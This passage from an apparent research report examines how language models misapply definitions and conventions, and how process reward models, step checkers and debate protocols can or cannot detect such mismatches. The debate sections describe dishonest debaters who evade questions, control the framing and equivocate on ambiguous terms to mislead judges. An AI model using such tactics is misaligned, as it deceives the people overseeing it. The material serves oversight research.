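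In *When Models Ignore Definitions* (February 2026), Thota, Rafatirad and colleagues looked for cases in which models use a term's familiar meaning instead of the stated one. They gave Claude Haiku 4.5, ChatGPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro 30 short problems in logic and circuit design. One prompt defined *AB*, which normally means "*A* and *B*", as "*A* or *B*". ChatGPT and Gemini simplified the expression using the usual meaning. Another prompt described a NAND gate that outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1, as an AND gate does. Claude rejected this description and used the standard NAND gate. This is partly defensible, since an engineer should query a mislabelled gate.

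Only seven of the 30 problems tested redefinitions, and the models got six, six and five of them right. Four failures in 21 attempts are too few to estimate a failure rate. The summary implies that Gemini made six errors across all 30 problems, but the list of failures shows eight. The individual examples are more useful than the percentages because they show that putting a definition in the prompt doesn't guarantee that a model will use it.

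A model can also stop following a definition as the text continues. In *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following*, Goworek and Dubossarsky (2026) told a small model, Qwen2.5-14B, to interpret one word as another and then complete a sentence. For example, if told to read "letter" as "mouse", the model should say that the cat chased the tiny gray "letter". Across 870 word pairs, such instructions raised the average probability of the substituted word from 0% to 59%. But adding one sentence that used "mouse" in its ordinary sense made "mouse" the likelier ending again.

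The same sentence had almost no effect when there was no instruction for it to undo. Long documents contain many ordinary uses of the words they redefine, so the problem could occur in practice, though larger models may be less susceptible.

### Units changed partway through a solution

In *Fragile Thoughts*, Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) came closer to a definition mismatch by changing the solution instead of the question. They gave 13 models the first steps of solutions to grade-school maths problems and asked them to finish. In one problem, Larry jogs for 30 minutes on each of eight days, and the question asks for the total in hours. The altered solution gives 14,400 seconds where the original gives 240 minutes.

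Those are the same length of time, so the altered step is true. A model that tracks the unit can divide by 3,600 and get the correct answer, 4 hours, but one that treats the number as minutes will divide by 60 and get 240 hours. The wrong answer comes from a definition mismatch, because it combines a true figure with a conversion factor for a different unit.

For comparison, Aravindan and Kejriwal put a false calculation, such as 9 × 4 = 15, into other solutions. They used 100 problems for each kind of change, and each model completed both the original and the altered version. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy the models lost. The last two rows are averages calculated from the results for individual models.

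| Models | Loss after a unit change | Loss after a false calculation |
|---|---|---|
| All 13 | 8.6 | 18.0 |
| Five small models (about 8 billion parameters or fewer) | 15.4 | 40.6 |
| Other eight models | 4.4 | 3.9 |

On average, false arithmetic did twice as much damage as a unit change, but the small models account for nearly all of that difference. For the larger models, a true step in an unexpected unit did about as much harm as a false calculation. One explanation is that a capable model can find a false calculation by redoing it, while redoing 240 × 60 = 14,400 reveals no error. The data are too limited to confirm this or rule it out. Each test had only 100 problems, so one percentage point is a single problem, and only the two largest losses from unit changes, by Ministral 3B and GPT-4o mini, were statistically significant.

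The 8.6 points are probably also an overestimate of how often models confused units. One question asks how many minutes David needs to wash 64 windows, and the altered solution gives 9,600 seconds instead of 160 minutes. GPT-4o mini answered 9,600 and labeled it as seconds, so it had the right duration but not in the requested unit. Other questions ask only "How long will it take?", so an answer in seconds would be correct but wouldn't match the number in the answer key. Aravindan and Kejriwal advise caution for this reason.

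Another of their examples is a better test of the joining step. Porche has three hours for her homework, and four assignments take 150 minutes in total. The altered solution gives the three hours as 10,800 seconds, so subtracting 150 from 10,800 would be a definition mismatch. Claude Sonnet 4.5 avoided this by returning to 180 minutes, and correctly found that 30 minutes were left. But it also said that 10,800 seconds was incorrect, although it equals three hours.

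The model reached the right answer by rejecting a true statement. A checker that did this would penalise a sound step. A later section covers the opposite fault, in which checkers accept false combinations. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also wrote the unit changes for the experiment, which may have made them easier for it to handle.

### Definitions on another page

One distribution agreement requires the distributor to report unauthorised use of the "Trademarks", and another part of the contract limits that word to the names listed in Exhibit A. When asked whether the distributor must report a confusingly similar name that isn't on the list, GPT-5.6 Terra answered wrongly without the definition and correctly with it.

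The two definitions of "trademark" differ in scope. The contract requires the distributor to report misuse of the Trademarks, and the similar name may well be a trademark in the ordinary sense, but a reader who combines these facts will infer a duty that the contract doesn't impose. The reporting clause contains no warning about this because people who draft contracts expect readers to know the definitions already and don't repeat them in every clause.

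Wu and Xiao built four sets of multiple-choice questions around terms like this one. The first uses made-up vocabularies for a trading desk and a restaurant group. Before writing any text, they decided whether each term would be a common word with a new meaning, an invented word or a word in its usual meaning. The other sets come from commercial contracts, the glossaries of 35 Reddit communities and the documentation of a cryptocurrency exchange. Each question has four options, and the models answered it with and without the definition.

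Two models answered the same 456 questions from the made-up vocabularies. Without definitions, their error rates were as follows.

| Kind of word | GPT-6 Astra | DeepSeek V4 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Common word with a new meaning | 36.5% | 44.2% |
| Invented word | 12.7% | 25.3% |
| Word in its usual meaning | 4.2% | 14.8% |
| All questions | 18.2% | 28.5% |

GPT-6 Astra got only 12.7% of the questions about invented words wrong, compared with the 75% expected from guessing among four options. It could not have known what the words meant, so the questions must have contained a lot of clues. It did much worse on redefined common words. This fits the idea that a familiar but wrong meaning causes more errors than no meaning, although each kind of word had its own questions, which may explain some of the difference.

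The 99.8% for following stated redefinitions and the 18.2% error rate here come from different questions. A fairer comparison uses the same 456 questions with and without an explanation of the term. Adding the explanation cut GPT-6 Astra's errors from 18.2% to 1.8%. This drop overstates how much the explanations help, because another model had drafted them from the source, and for 69% of the questions, choosing the option that shared the most words with the explanation would have given the right answer. On the 143 questions where word matching failed, the explanations still cut DeepSeek V4 Flash's errors from 30.8% to 9.1%.

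Errors were also common on real documents. Wu and Xiao estimated that GPT-5.6 Terra would get 13.2% of their 6,529 contract questions wrong without the definitions. On the Reddit and cryptocurrency questions, error rates ranged from 14.6% to 30.1%, but the answer keys for those two sets are much less reliable.

### Why asking again gives little warning

A common way to check a model is to ask the same question several times and see whether the answers agree. This works when errors are random, but a model that misreads a term may misread it the same way every time. Wu and Xiao call an error stable if the model repeats the same wrong answer whenever they ask.

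They first had DeepSeek V4 Flash give its most likely answer to each of 761 questions from the made-up vocabularies, without definitions, and it got 229 wrong. They then drew ten more answers to each question with some randomness. On 93 of the 229 questions (40.6%), all ten repeated the same wrong answer. On another 61, all ten were correct, which is odd because the first answer was supposed to be the model's most likely one.

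A majority vote among the ten answers was still wrong on 142 of the 229 questions, or 62%. Voting did not correct 65% of the errors on redefined common words, compared with 43% of the errors on words in their usual meaning, but the second figure is based on only 21 errors.

The model's stated confidence was no better than disagreement among the ten answers at warning of errors. Each measure was scored by how often it rated a randomly chosen wrong answer as less reliable than a randomly chosen right one, so guessing would score 50%. On redefined common words, disagreement scored 56% and stated confidence 46%. Across all kinds of words, both scored about 62%.

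Confidence was more informative when the definition was available. Jev, a model from TypeSafe AI that reports its own confidence, ranked 64% of such pairs correctly without definitions and 82% with explanations drafted from the source. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the explanations also changed which questions Jev got wrong.

Asking a different model may not help much either. DeepSeek V4 Flash also answered incorrectly on 78% of the questions that GPT-6 Astra got wrong. If the two models' errors were unrelated, the overlap would be about 29%. Some of the overlap is because some questions are harder for all models. But an overseer that sees the same passage as the model, without the definition, is likely to find the same wrong reading plausible.

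### What supplying the definition repairs

On the 761 questions, adding the source's own definition raised DeepSeek V4 Flash's accuracy from 70% to 97%, correcting 209 errors and introducing only six. When Wu and Xiao instead had the model explain the term from its own knowledge, accuracy reached only 71%, because the explanation corrected 86 answers but made 79 correct ones wrong. Without the source's definition, a model can only produce a guess, often the same ordinary meaning that misled it. Prompting a model to define its terms first is therefore a poor substitute for giving it the source's definitions.

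The remedy was less effective for contracts. Wu and Xiao gave GPT-5.6 Terra 1,500 questions, deliberately including many difficult ones. Adding the contract's definitions corrected 163 of the model's 320 errors, about half, but turned 83 correct answers into wrong ones, so accuracy rose only from 78.7% to 84.0%.

A definition may refer to another clause or an exhibit, so supplying it alone isn't always enough. In one case, the answer depended on an exhibit redacted from the contract. A model sorted the 157 remaining errors by apparent cause. It assigned 53 to the earlier reading prevailing despite the definition, 39 to a faulty question and 35 to missing links between the definition and other material. These labels are only suggestive, since no person confirmed them.

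On a separate set of 671 contract questions written to test definitions, the contract's own wording raised accuracy from 77.2% to 98.2%, so the half that remained is not a fixed limit for contracts. Wu and Xiao built the two sets differently, and the larger one probably contains more questions that need information beyond the definition.

Many AI systems search a long document and show the model only a few passages, which may not include the definition it needs. In tests on the contracts, each search returned eight passages, and these included the needed definition in only 29% to 44% of cases. A simple remedy is to add the definition of every defined term that the system detects. On 1,200 questions, this raised accuracy to 88.2%, from 82.1% with the best search method.

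The study's main weakness is that models drafted most of the questions and all the answer keys. Two other models checked 20 questions from each set. Both agreed with the key on 18 questions from the made-up vocabularies and 13 from the contracts, but on only three from Reddit and five from the cryptocurrency documentation. One of the researchers reviewed 27 of these 80 questions, most of them chosen because the models had disagreed. The source supported the key for 10 questions, 14 were faulty or lacked enough evidence, and three were borderline. Because the review focused on doubtful questions, its results can't be used to estimate how many keys are bad overall, and most keys remain unchecked.

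The error rates also don't measure how often missing definitions cause problems in ordinary work, because the questions were designed to depend on definitions. On two public tests of contract reading, adding definitions changed the scores by at most 1.1 points.

### Conventions that nobody stated

When a source omits part of a definition, a model may fill the gap without mentioning it. Ejaz, Peña and Herbold (July 2026) tested this in *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology*, using 4,618 definitions from an international standard and a falsified version of each. They made 2,678 of the false versions by cutting a qualifying phrase and the rest by replacing words. They then asked six models whether each definition was correct and why.

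The standard defines standby redundancy as the use of spare parts that stay inactive until a failure occurs "in a primary element". The researchers cut the last four words, so the definition no longer specified what had to fail. GPT-5.2 accepted the shortened version, but its explanation restored the missing phrase from the model's own knowledge, describing the spare part taking over when the primary element fails. A reader who sees "floor 3.50 m" and assumes the usual datum does the same thing, which is harmless only if the author meant that datum.

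Claude Opus 4.6 accepted 37% of the falsified definitions overall and 52% of those with a phrase removed. Ejaz and colleagues read a sample of 50 of these acceptances and judged that in 62% of them the model had noticed or touched on the flaw but explained it away. An overseer may therefore find evidence of a problem in the model's explanation even when its verdict is "correct".

Most of the other five models tended to reject definitions whether or not they were correct. The five rejected between 90% and 96% of the falsified definitions, but also between 62% and 84% of the correct ones, often for invented reasons. Opus 4.6 rejected only 25% of the correct ones.

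Accepting a shortened definition isn't always a serious mistake. The prompt asked only whether the definition was correct and didn't say how complete it had to be. The models also never had to use the definitions in an argument. The experiment therefore shows that models can overlook a missing qualifier, but not how often this leads to a false conclusion.

Thota and colleagues tested unstated conventions more directly. One of their problems asks what happens to a flip-flop, a circuit that stores a single bit, when its reset input is 1. Some flip-flops reset on a 1 and others on a 0, and the problem doesn't specify which kind this is. All three models assumed that a 1 resets the circuit. An engineer might assume the same and often be right, but the researchers marked the answer wrong because the models didn't state the assumption. Someone who applied the answer to a circuit that resets on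 a 0 would have no warning that it relied on the other convention.

The evidence that models have trouble is therefore strongest for definitions stated elsewhere in the source. For conventions that nobody stated, the evidence comes from shortened definitions and a few circuit problems. A model that sees only an extract often can't tell which case applies. Wu and Xiao's multiple-choice questions didn't let models look up or ask about definitions, so the error rates measure how often models guess wrong when they have to guess. An agent that can search the whole contract and ask questions might do considerably better, if it recognises that a familiar word needs looking up.

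## What a step-by-step checker can and cannot see in theory

To catch definition mismatches by checking each step of the reasoning that the models produced in these experiments, an overseer has to know which step is wrong and what information would reveal it. Database researchers worked on a similar problem in the 1990s, when organisations were linking systems that recorded the same quantities in different units and currencies.

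### Facts with their conventions attached

*Using Semantic Values to Facilitate Interoperability Among Heterogeneous Information Systems* (Siegel, Sciore and Rosenthal, 1993) defines a semantic value as a piece of data together with its context, such as its unit, currency or scale. For example, 4 with the unit "feet" and 48 with the unit "inches" represent the same length. To compare two semantic values, a program first uses a conversion function to put both into the same context.

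*Context Interchange* (Goh, Bressan and colleagues, 1997) applied the idea to statements in databases, treating each as true relative to the context of its source. It used a notation from the computer scientist John McCarthy, in which ist(*c*, *p*) means that statement *p* is true in context *c*. In the paper's example, a user asks which companies earn more than they spend. One database gives the revenue of NTT, the Japanese telephone company, as 1,000,000, in thousands of yen. Another gives its expenses as 5,000,000, in dollars. Comparing the numbers without converting them suggests that NTT lost money, but at the example's exchange rate its revenue was $9.6 million, so it made a profit.

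The two facts about the house in Broward County look like this in the same notation:

ist(NGVD 29, the floor is at 3.50 m)

ist(NAVD 88, the crest is at 3.20 m)

The owner relied on a sound rule that a house stays dry if its floor is higher than the flood crest, with both heights measured from the same datum. The owner's two heights were measured from different datums, so the rule did not apply. Converting the floor height to NAVD 88 gives 3.04 m, which can be compared with the crest and is below it.

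A joining step is valid only if the two facts use the same conventions or a conversion comes first. Both facts are true in their own contexts, so the flaw is in the joining step. Copying "3.50 m" without its datum in an earlier step does no harm by itself, because the same unlabelled number would have given the right clearance if the forecast had also used NGVD 29.

How closely the conventions must agree depends on the operation. Subtracting a crest from a floor height requires measuring both from the same datum. Comparing how far the water rose at two gauges works even if their zeros differ, because subtracting each gauge's earlier reading from its later one cancels its zero.

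Some conversions are impossible. Siegel and colleagues point out that a program can convert "Paris" to "France" but can't convert "France" to a city. Mismatches of scope, such as the one between the two populations in the burglary example, often can't be fixed by conversion either. Whether other conversions are valid depends on the purpose. A share's latest trade price and its closing price may be interchangeable in one application, while in another it may be reasonable not to compare them. In such cases, a checker needs information about the answer's purpose before it can mark the step as wrong.

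### Three checkers for the flood

*Error Typing for Smarter Rewards* (Pala, Sharma et al., 2025) describes the usual input to a PRM as the question, all the earlier steps and the current step. *Right Is Not Enough* (Guo, Yang et al., 2025) likewise calls a step correct if it follows logically from the problem and the steps before it. Both papers are about mathematics, where the problem normally contains every fact the solver needs. In the flood example, the certificate and the forecast are separate documents that the PRM's input doesn't include.

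Suppose three checkers examine the owner's reasoning. A statement checker looks up whether each sentence is true on its own. A chain checker has the usual PRM input. A source checker also has the certificate and the forecast. The table shows what each could detect if it used its information perfectly.

| Where the source states the convention | Statement checker | Chain checker | Source checker |
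|---|---|---|---|
| Beside the fact | Nothing wrong | The mismatch, if the chain includes both labels | The mismatch |
| Elsewhere in the source | Nothing wrong | The mismatch, if the chain includes both definitions | The mismatch, if it has the right pages |
| Nowhere | Nothing wrong | Only that the labels are missing | Only that the source gives no convention |

The statement checker finds 3.50 m on the certificate and 3.20 m in the forecast, and confirms that 3.50 − 3.20 = 0.30. It could reject "the house stays dry" if it were given the outcome, but the forecast is used before the outcome is known.

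The chain checker can use only what the reasoner copied into the chain. If the chain reads "3.50 m above NGVD 29" and "3.20 m above NAVD 88", the checker has the information it needs to reject the subtraction. Without the labels, it cannot determine which datum each height was measured from.

Access to sources helps only if the checker makes the right comparison. *Grounding the Score* (2026) describes a PRM for questions about images that checks a step's premises against the image, and a failed premise can sharply lower the score of the whole solution. A similar checker for documents would catch a misread certificate, but here the certificate does give 3.50 m, so the premise passes. To find the mismatch, the checker has to look up both datums and compare them. It also needs the page that defines them, and the searches in Wu and Xiao's contract tests often failed to return such pages.

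### When the same text fits two worlds

Suppose a chain contains only the two unlabelled heights, the subtraction and the conclusion that the house stays dry. The same text could describe a case where both heights use NAVD 88 and the reasoning is sound, or one where the floor height uses NGVD 29 and the house floods.

Let *q* be the probability that a checker flags this text. The checker has nothing else to go on, so *q* is the same in both worlds. Its false-alarm rate, the share of sound chains it flags, is *q*. Its miss rate, the share of mismatched chains it passes, is 1 − *q*. Therefore

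miss rate + false-alarm rate = (1 − *q*) + *q* = 1.

A checker that passes everything has a miss rate of 1 and a false-alarm rate of 0. One that flags everything has the reverse, and one that tosses a coin has 0.5 for each, so the two rates add up to 1 in all three cases. A more capable model can't lower that total on this text, because the text lacks the information it would need. The same limit applies to a source checker when the documents don't give that information either.

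The limit is looser in practice because real chains vary. If a fifth of chains keep both labels, whether or not the datums match, an ideal checker makes no mistakes on that fifth, and its two error rates can add up to as little as 0.8. They can't add up to less if the remaining texts are equally likely whether or not the datums match.

Background knowledge offers one way around this limit. The argument fixes the sum of two rates, but an overseer cares more about the number of errors and the harm they do. Suppose 1,000 identical chains combine an old Broward certificate with a current forecast, and 900 of them mix datums. Flagging all 1,000 catches the 900 errors and raises 100 false alarms. This is better than flagging none whenever a miss does more than a ninth as much harm as a false alarm.

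Knowledge can also make a clue in the text useful. If a chain gives the certificate's date as 1994, a checker can use the history of the datums to flag a likely mismatch. This works best for conventions with a well-known history. It is much less promising for private definitions, since a model's accuracy barely improved when Wu and Xiao had it explain terms from its own knowledge.

A checker can also require the reasoner to state its conventions. The labelling instructions of *VersaPRM* (2025) offer a precedent, since they call for marking a step as bad if verifying it would take extensive effort, even if it might be correct. A checker for heights could similarly reject any subtraction that doesn't name both datums. This rule avoids the problem of the two worlds because the text shows whether both datums are named.

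Many sound chains fail the rule, but the reasoner can usually repair them by adding a few words. A wrong datum would then be an ordinary false statement, which a statement checker with the certificate can catch. The rule seems well worth the extra work when the steps are few and the stakes are high.

It is harder to say what a reasoner must state about scope. A population figure may need a boundary, a date, a rule for who counts as a resident and the edition of the data. In *SoK*, Kekatos, Nestoridis and colleagues (2026) surveyed 121 works related to formal methods for fact-checking and found no generally adopted language for specifying such details. They propose developing one that covers time interval, population, measure and data revision, among other things.

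### From step scores to a verdict on the chain

To score a whole solution, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, multiplied the step scores and interpreted the product as the probability that every step is correct. Other common rules take the lowest, average or last score. The geometric mean, the *n*th root of the product of *n* scores, removes most of the effect of solution length.

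The table applies these rules to three invented cases. In the first, a PRM detects the bad joining step in the four-step flood chain and scores it 0.2 and the other three steps 0.95. In the second, the PRM misses the error and scores all four steps 0.95. The third case, in the last column, is a careful chain that also looks up the shift and converts the floor height, so it has six steps, each scored 0.95.

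| Rule | Mismatch recognised | Mismatch missed | Careful chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | 0.17 | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| Minimum | 0.20 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Geometric mean | 0.64 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Arithmetic mean | 0.76 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Maximum | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Last step | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

If the PRM gives the mismatched step a low score, the product and the minimum give the whole chain a low score too. The arithmetic mean lets the three good steps partly offset the bad one, and the maximum is unaffected by it. *The Bidirectional Process Reward Model* (2025) uses the minimum because a single error invalidates a proof, although the arithmetic mean did slightly better in its tests. The last-step rule misses the error if the PRM checks only whether "the house stays dry" follows from a margin of 0.30 m, because that inference is valid.

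If the PRM misses the mismatch, no rule for combining step scores can recover it. The product is higher for the flawed chain than for the careful one, because the conversion adds two steps and each step lowers the score a little. Lightman and colleagues mention this slight bias against longer solutions. It made little difference in their results, where choosing among 1,860 attempts per problem solved 78.2% of problems with the product and 77.6% with the minimum.

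A more recent test suggests that the choice can matter when a solution leaves something out. Zheng (2026), in *StrictPRMBench*, deleted a step from a solution to leave a gap in the argument, and put the shortened copy among 32 candidates. The winning candidate changed more often under the product than under the geometric mean, by an average of 9.6 percentage points across seven scoring models and two sets of maths problems. For the Qwen PRM, whose developers used the product in a published evaluation, the difference was only one or two points and not statistically significant. A missing conversion is the same general kind of omission, though these problems weren't about conventions.

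Another approach looks for the first error. Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, judge each prefix, meaning the chain up to a given step. A prefix that contains an error is wrong, and so is every longer prefix. The flood chain is correct through its second step and wrong from the third onwards, so this approach identifies the step that needs a conversion. It also avoids judging the conclusion separately. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) labels only the first error because it can be ambiguous what counts as correct afterwards.

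These rules don't define what makes a step correct, and one formal definition gives inconsistent results for the flood example. *Step-by-Step Reasoning for Math Problems via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2024) assumes that a solution reaches the right answer if all its steps are correct and a wrong one if any step is incorrect. In the part of the water district where the datums differ by only 0.18 m, the house does stay dry, so the definition counts the careless subtraction as correct there. It counts the chain as faulty in Broward County, although the reasoning is the same.

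### Labels from readers and labels from answers

The labels that train a PRM can come from people or models reading each step. Lightman and colleagues collected about 800,000 labels this way, marking steps as positive, negative or neutral and stopping at the first negative one.

Their labellers had the correct final answer but no worked solution, and most of the solutions they read had wrong answers. Knowing the answer could help a labeller catch a definition mismatch. A labeller who knows that the house floods will know that the flood chain contains an error and look for it, even if every line seems fine. But without knowing the datums, the labeller may still blame the wrong line. When nobody knows the answer, as with a real forecast, the labeller has no such warning.

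A model can do the reading instead. The labelling prompt in *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tells a model to reject any paragraph that is incorrect, unsupported or dependent on an earlier mistake. The prompt would justify rejecting an unlabelled subtraction as unsupported, but the model is given only the problem and the solution, so it has the same limit as the chain checker.

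The other way to get labels is Monte Carlo estimation. Instead of judging the step, a model continues the solution from it several times, and a program counts how many continuations reach the reference answer. Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026) distinguish two versions in *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*. A soft label is the share of continuations that succeed, while a hard label is 1 if at least one succeeds and 0 otherwise.

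Suppose the reference answer is that the water reaches 0.16 m above the floor. A model continues eight times from "3.50 − 3.20 = 0.30 m" and concludes every time that the house stays dry, so both labels are 0. An advantage of this method over labelling steps by reading them is that it penalises a step that looks sound to any reader of the chain. It can do so because whoever wrote the reference answer knew the datums.

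This check works only if the reference answer uses the right convention. If the reference answer also subtracts the unconverted heights, the faulty step gets full marks and a chain that converts them gets none. The check also depends on the question. When the datums differ by only 0.18 m, the careless step still leads to the right answer to "Will the house flood?" and is rewarded, just as it is under outcome supervision. Asking for the clearance would expose the error.

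Monte Carlo labels can also be wrong. If every continuation from "The floor is at 3.50 m" subtracts without converting the height, that true statement gets a 0 too. If one continuation in eight goes back and converts the height, the faulty subtraction gets a soft label of 0.125 but a hard label of 1. Xie and colleagues found both kinds of error in maths problems. Hard labels agreed with human labels on only 61% to 67% of steps, depending on which model wrote the continuations. Agreement improved when the researchers excluded continuations that succeeded by correcting the step being labelled.

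Jia and colleagues object more generally that these labels measure what happens after a step instead of whether the step is correct. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, notes that the two could be independent. In Guo and colleagues' study, two models gave the right answer to 80.1% of 146 competition problems, but human experts judged the reasoning sound on only 39.7%. For definition mismatches, though, this weakness also makes the method useful, because only the answer contains information about the missing convention.

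A PRM trained on such labels still takes only the chain as input. Suppose 30% of chains with the same text have a hidden mismatch and are labelled 0, and the rest are labelled 1. Standard training pushes the PRM's score towards the average label, so it gives all of these chains 0.7. That score reflects how common the mismatch is but doesn't show which chains contain one.

### Splitting claims and proving them

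Automatic fact-checkers often split a complex claim into short statements and verify each one. Kekatos and colleagues found no accepted test of whether such splitting preserves truth. The flood example shows how splitting can fail. "The floor is at 3.50 m", "the crest is at 3.20 m" and "3.50 is greater than 3.20" all pass, but only the unsplit argument connects the two heights. Making each statement self-contained may not help, because software that replaces "it" with "the floor" may still omit the datum for its height, or the population or period that a statistic covers.

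Formal proof has a similar weakness. A program that receives *floor* = 3.50 and *crest* = 3.20 can prove that *floor* is greater than *crest*. The proof is valid, but it is about the formula rather than the house. Kekatos and colleagues call the result of such a mistranslation a "confidently wrong certificate" and consider it worse than no certificate, because it survives scrutiny that a bare prediction would not. If the translation had kept the datum with each height, as in Goh and colleagues' notation, the program could not have proved that the house stays dry.

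*Logical Soundness Is Not a Reliable Criterion for Neurosymbolic Fact-Checking with LLMs* (Chan, Gaizauskas and Zhao, 2026) argues that even a faithful translation isn't enough, because people infer more from a sentence than logically follows from it. "Tariffs for France will go up 10%" logically implies "tariffs will go up for France or some other European countries". But someone who reads the second sentence will think that other countries may be affected, which the first doesn't support. This is a position paper with constructed examples, so it doesn't show how often such sentences get past real fact-checkers.

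The argument applies to an answer that leaves the reader to combine the facts. "The crest will reach 3.20 m above NAVD 88, and the floor is 3.50 m above NGVD 29" is true and properly labelled. A homeowner who has never heard of either datum will compare the two numbers and conclude that the house is safe. Because the homeowner makes the comparison, the answer contains no faulty step for a step checker to reject.

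Chan and colleagues argue that showing users the full derivation and letting them judge isn't enough, because many won't inspect it or won't be able to spot the problem. They suggest having a language model list the conclusions readers are likely to draw, checking those too, and lowering the claim's score for each one that lacks support. For the flood, the list would probably include "the floor is above the water". Checking that sentence requires converting one of the heights.

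## What debate theory says about ambiguous terms

A step checker may pass the flood chain because every line in it is true. Debate adds an opponent with a reason to keep looking for errors. In theory, an opponent who knows about a mismatch in definitions can usually expose it, provided the rules let the opponent hold the other side to one definition and dispute the step that combines the facts. The theory offers little help if both debaters have made the same mistake.

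### One flaw is enough

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training models with a game in which two agents answer the same question, then take turns making short statements up to a limit. A human judge picks the agent that gave the most true and useful information, and one agent's win is the other's loss. The proposal assumes that in this game it is "harder to lie than to refute a lie". The researchers argued for this assumption but said that only experiments could show whether it holds in a particular setting.

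In the paper's example, the question is where to go on holiday. Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate ends when one agent no longer expects to change the judge's mind. The full case for either place is a huge tree of points and counterpoints, but a debate follows a single path through it, so the judge hears nothing about beaches or the weather in February. An agent loses if it abandons its path, for example by suggesting Hawaii instead. If both agents choose their moves well, the winner probably has the better case overall.

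The same method can settle a calculation that is too long for the judge to check. Suppose Alice states how many primes are below about a million. She must also state how many are in each half of the range. If her total is wrong, at least one of the two counts must be wrong, and Bob picks a wrong one. They repeat this on the half he picked, and after about 20 halvings they disagree about a single number, which the judge checks for primality. The judge can safely add the two counts at each step because Irving and colleagues defined each range to include its lower end and exclude its upper end, so every number in a range falls in exactly one half.

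To find out how much a judge could settle this way, they replaced the person with a program that runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. Alone, such a program can solve the problems in the class P. If an agent gives it a proposed solution to check, such as a filled-in timetable, it can handle the class NP. If two agents debate for a polynomial number of turns, it can handle PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and unlimited time. Perfect play in Go, with a limit on the number of turns, is one such problem, and a judge who knows only the rules can settle it by watching two perfect players and counting the score.

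The theorem assumes optimal play, so both agents always find the best move, whatever computing power that takes. Irving and colleagues present it as an analogy and don't expect real models to solve every problem in PSPACE. For definition mismatches, the more important assumption is that every statement has exactly one meaning. This holds in the theorem because the judge is a program evaluating a formula, but it may not hold when debaters use English.

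### True claims in a misleading framework

In the second half of 2019, a team at OpenAI that included Christiano, Irving and Elizabeth Barnes tested debate with people. One debater argued honestly for the correct answer, and the other argued for a worse one by any means available. Most of the questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short problems that confuse most people but need little mathematics. The team wanted judges to find the right answer more than 90% of the time after reading for at most ten minutes.

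Free-form debates fell short of this, even when smart and motivated judges spent about an hour on them. Dishonest debaters dodged questions, pretended not to understand them or asked new ones. They also often gained control of how the debate approached the problem, broke it down in the wrong way, and filled in this framework with claims that were individually true but led to the wrong answer. An honest debater who could only attack those claims tended to do badly. The flood example has the same structure, since the framework is "compare 3.50 with 3.20" and both numbers are right.

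The team then gave the debates a fixed structure. Each debater supports an answer with several claims, the other side objects to some of them, and the next round covers only one of the disputed claims. The judge decides the last, narrow dispute. This structure makes evasion harder, but an honest debater has no claim to dispute if every claim is true.

Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* describes the remedy, which is to include an extra question in every round asking which answer is better given the claims in that round. If the claims don't support the conclusion, the honest debater can choose that question for the next round and explain why. In a debate about the flood, this lets the debaters dispute the step that joins the claims. Without it, the judge would rule on whether the certificate gives 3.50 m or whether the forecast gives 3.20 m, and the side arguing that the house stays dry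 would win either way.

### Primes between 0, 5 and 10

Splitting an argument into small claims also removes context. Debaters had about 250 characters to refer to concepts that were often unfamiliar to the judge, so many claims were ambiguous.

A dishonest debater can exploit an ambiguous claim *X* that supports the conclusion *Y*. If *X* means *X₁*, it is true but doesn't imply *Y*. If it means *X₂*, it implies *Y* but is false. When the opponent disputes *X*, the debater says it meant *X₁*. When the opponent disputes the step from *X* to *Y*, the debater says it meant *X₂*. This is equivocation in which the debater chooses a meaning only after the opponent objects. The judge can't simply penalise ambiguous claims, because the honest debater has the same limited space and makes them too.

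The team illustrated the problem by counting primes. There are four primes up to 10 (2, 3, 5 and 7), but the dishonest debater wants to show that there are five. The debater claims that there are three primes between 0 and 5 and two between 5 and 10. When asked to defend these claims, the debater lists 2, 3 and 5 for the first and 5 and 7 for the second. The table shows what happens if the debater has to use one reading of "between" throughout.

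| Reading of "between" | Primes between 0 and 5 | Primes between 5 and 10 | What is wrong with the argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both ends count | 3 | 2 | Adding the claims counts 5 twice |
| Only the upper end counts | 3 | 1 | The claim about 5 to 10 is false |
| Only the lower end counts | 2 | 2 | The claim about 0 to 5 is false |
| Neither end counts | 2 | 1 | Both claims are false |

The argument fails at some point under every consistent reading, so the debater has to avoid choosing one. For example, a debater who includes only the upper endpoint of the range from 0 to 5, and only the lower endpoint of the range from 5 to 10, has combined two true facts stated under different conventions, which is a definition mismatch.

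### The displacement of an iceberg

One of the physics debates involved a term that is harder to define. An iceberg containing a large air bubble floats in a tub of water, and the air escapes. The dishonest debater argued that the iceberg's displacement increases, so water spills over the rim.

Suppose the ice weighs 90 kg. The whole object then displaces 90 litres of fresh water, both before and after the air escapes. At first, 60 litres of ice and 30 litres of air are below the waterline. When the air escapes and water fills the hole, the ice sinks until 90 litres of it are below the waterline.

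The claim that the iceberg's displacement increases is true if "the iceberg" means only the ice, whose displacement rises from 60 litres to 90. The claim that a larger displacement makes water spill over uses the term more broadly. It is true if "the iceberg" means the ice and the air together, but their displacement stays at 90 litres.

The team found other ambiguities in "the displacement due to the iceberg". The phrase could mean the volume of ice under the water or the water that the iceberg's weight pushes aside, and it could include displaced air. "Weight" also has two reasonable meanings, which differ slightly because the surrounding air holds the iceberg up a little. An honest debater could try to explain the switch in meaning to the judge, but this took up much of the available space and didn't work reliably. The team expected worse trouble with less familiar concepts.

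### "Above which zero?"

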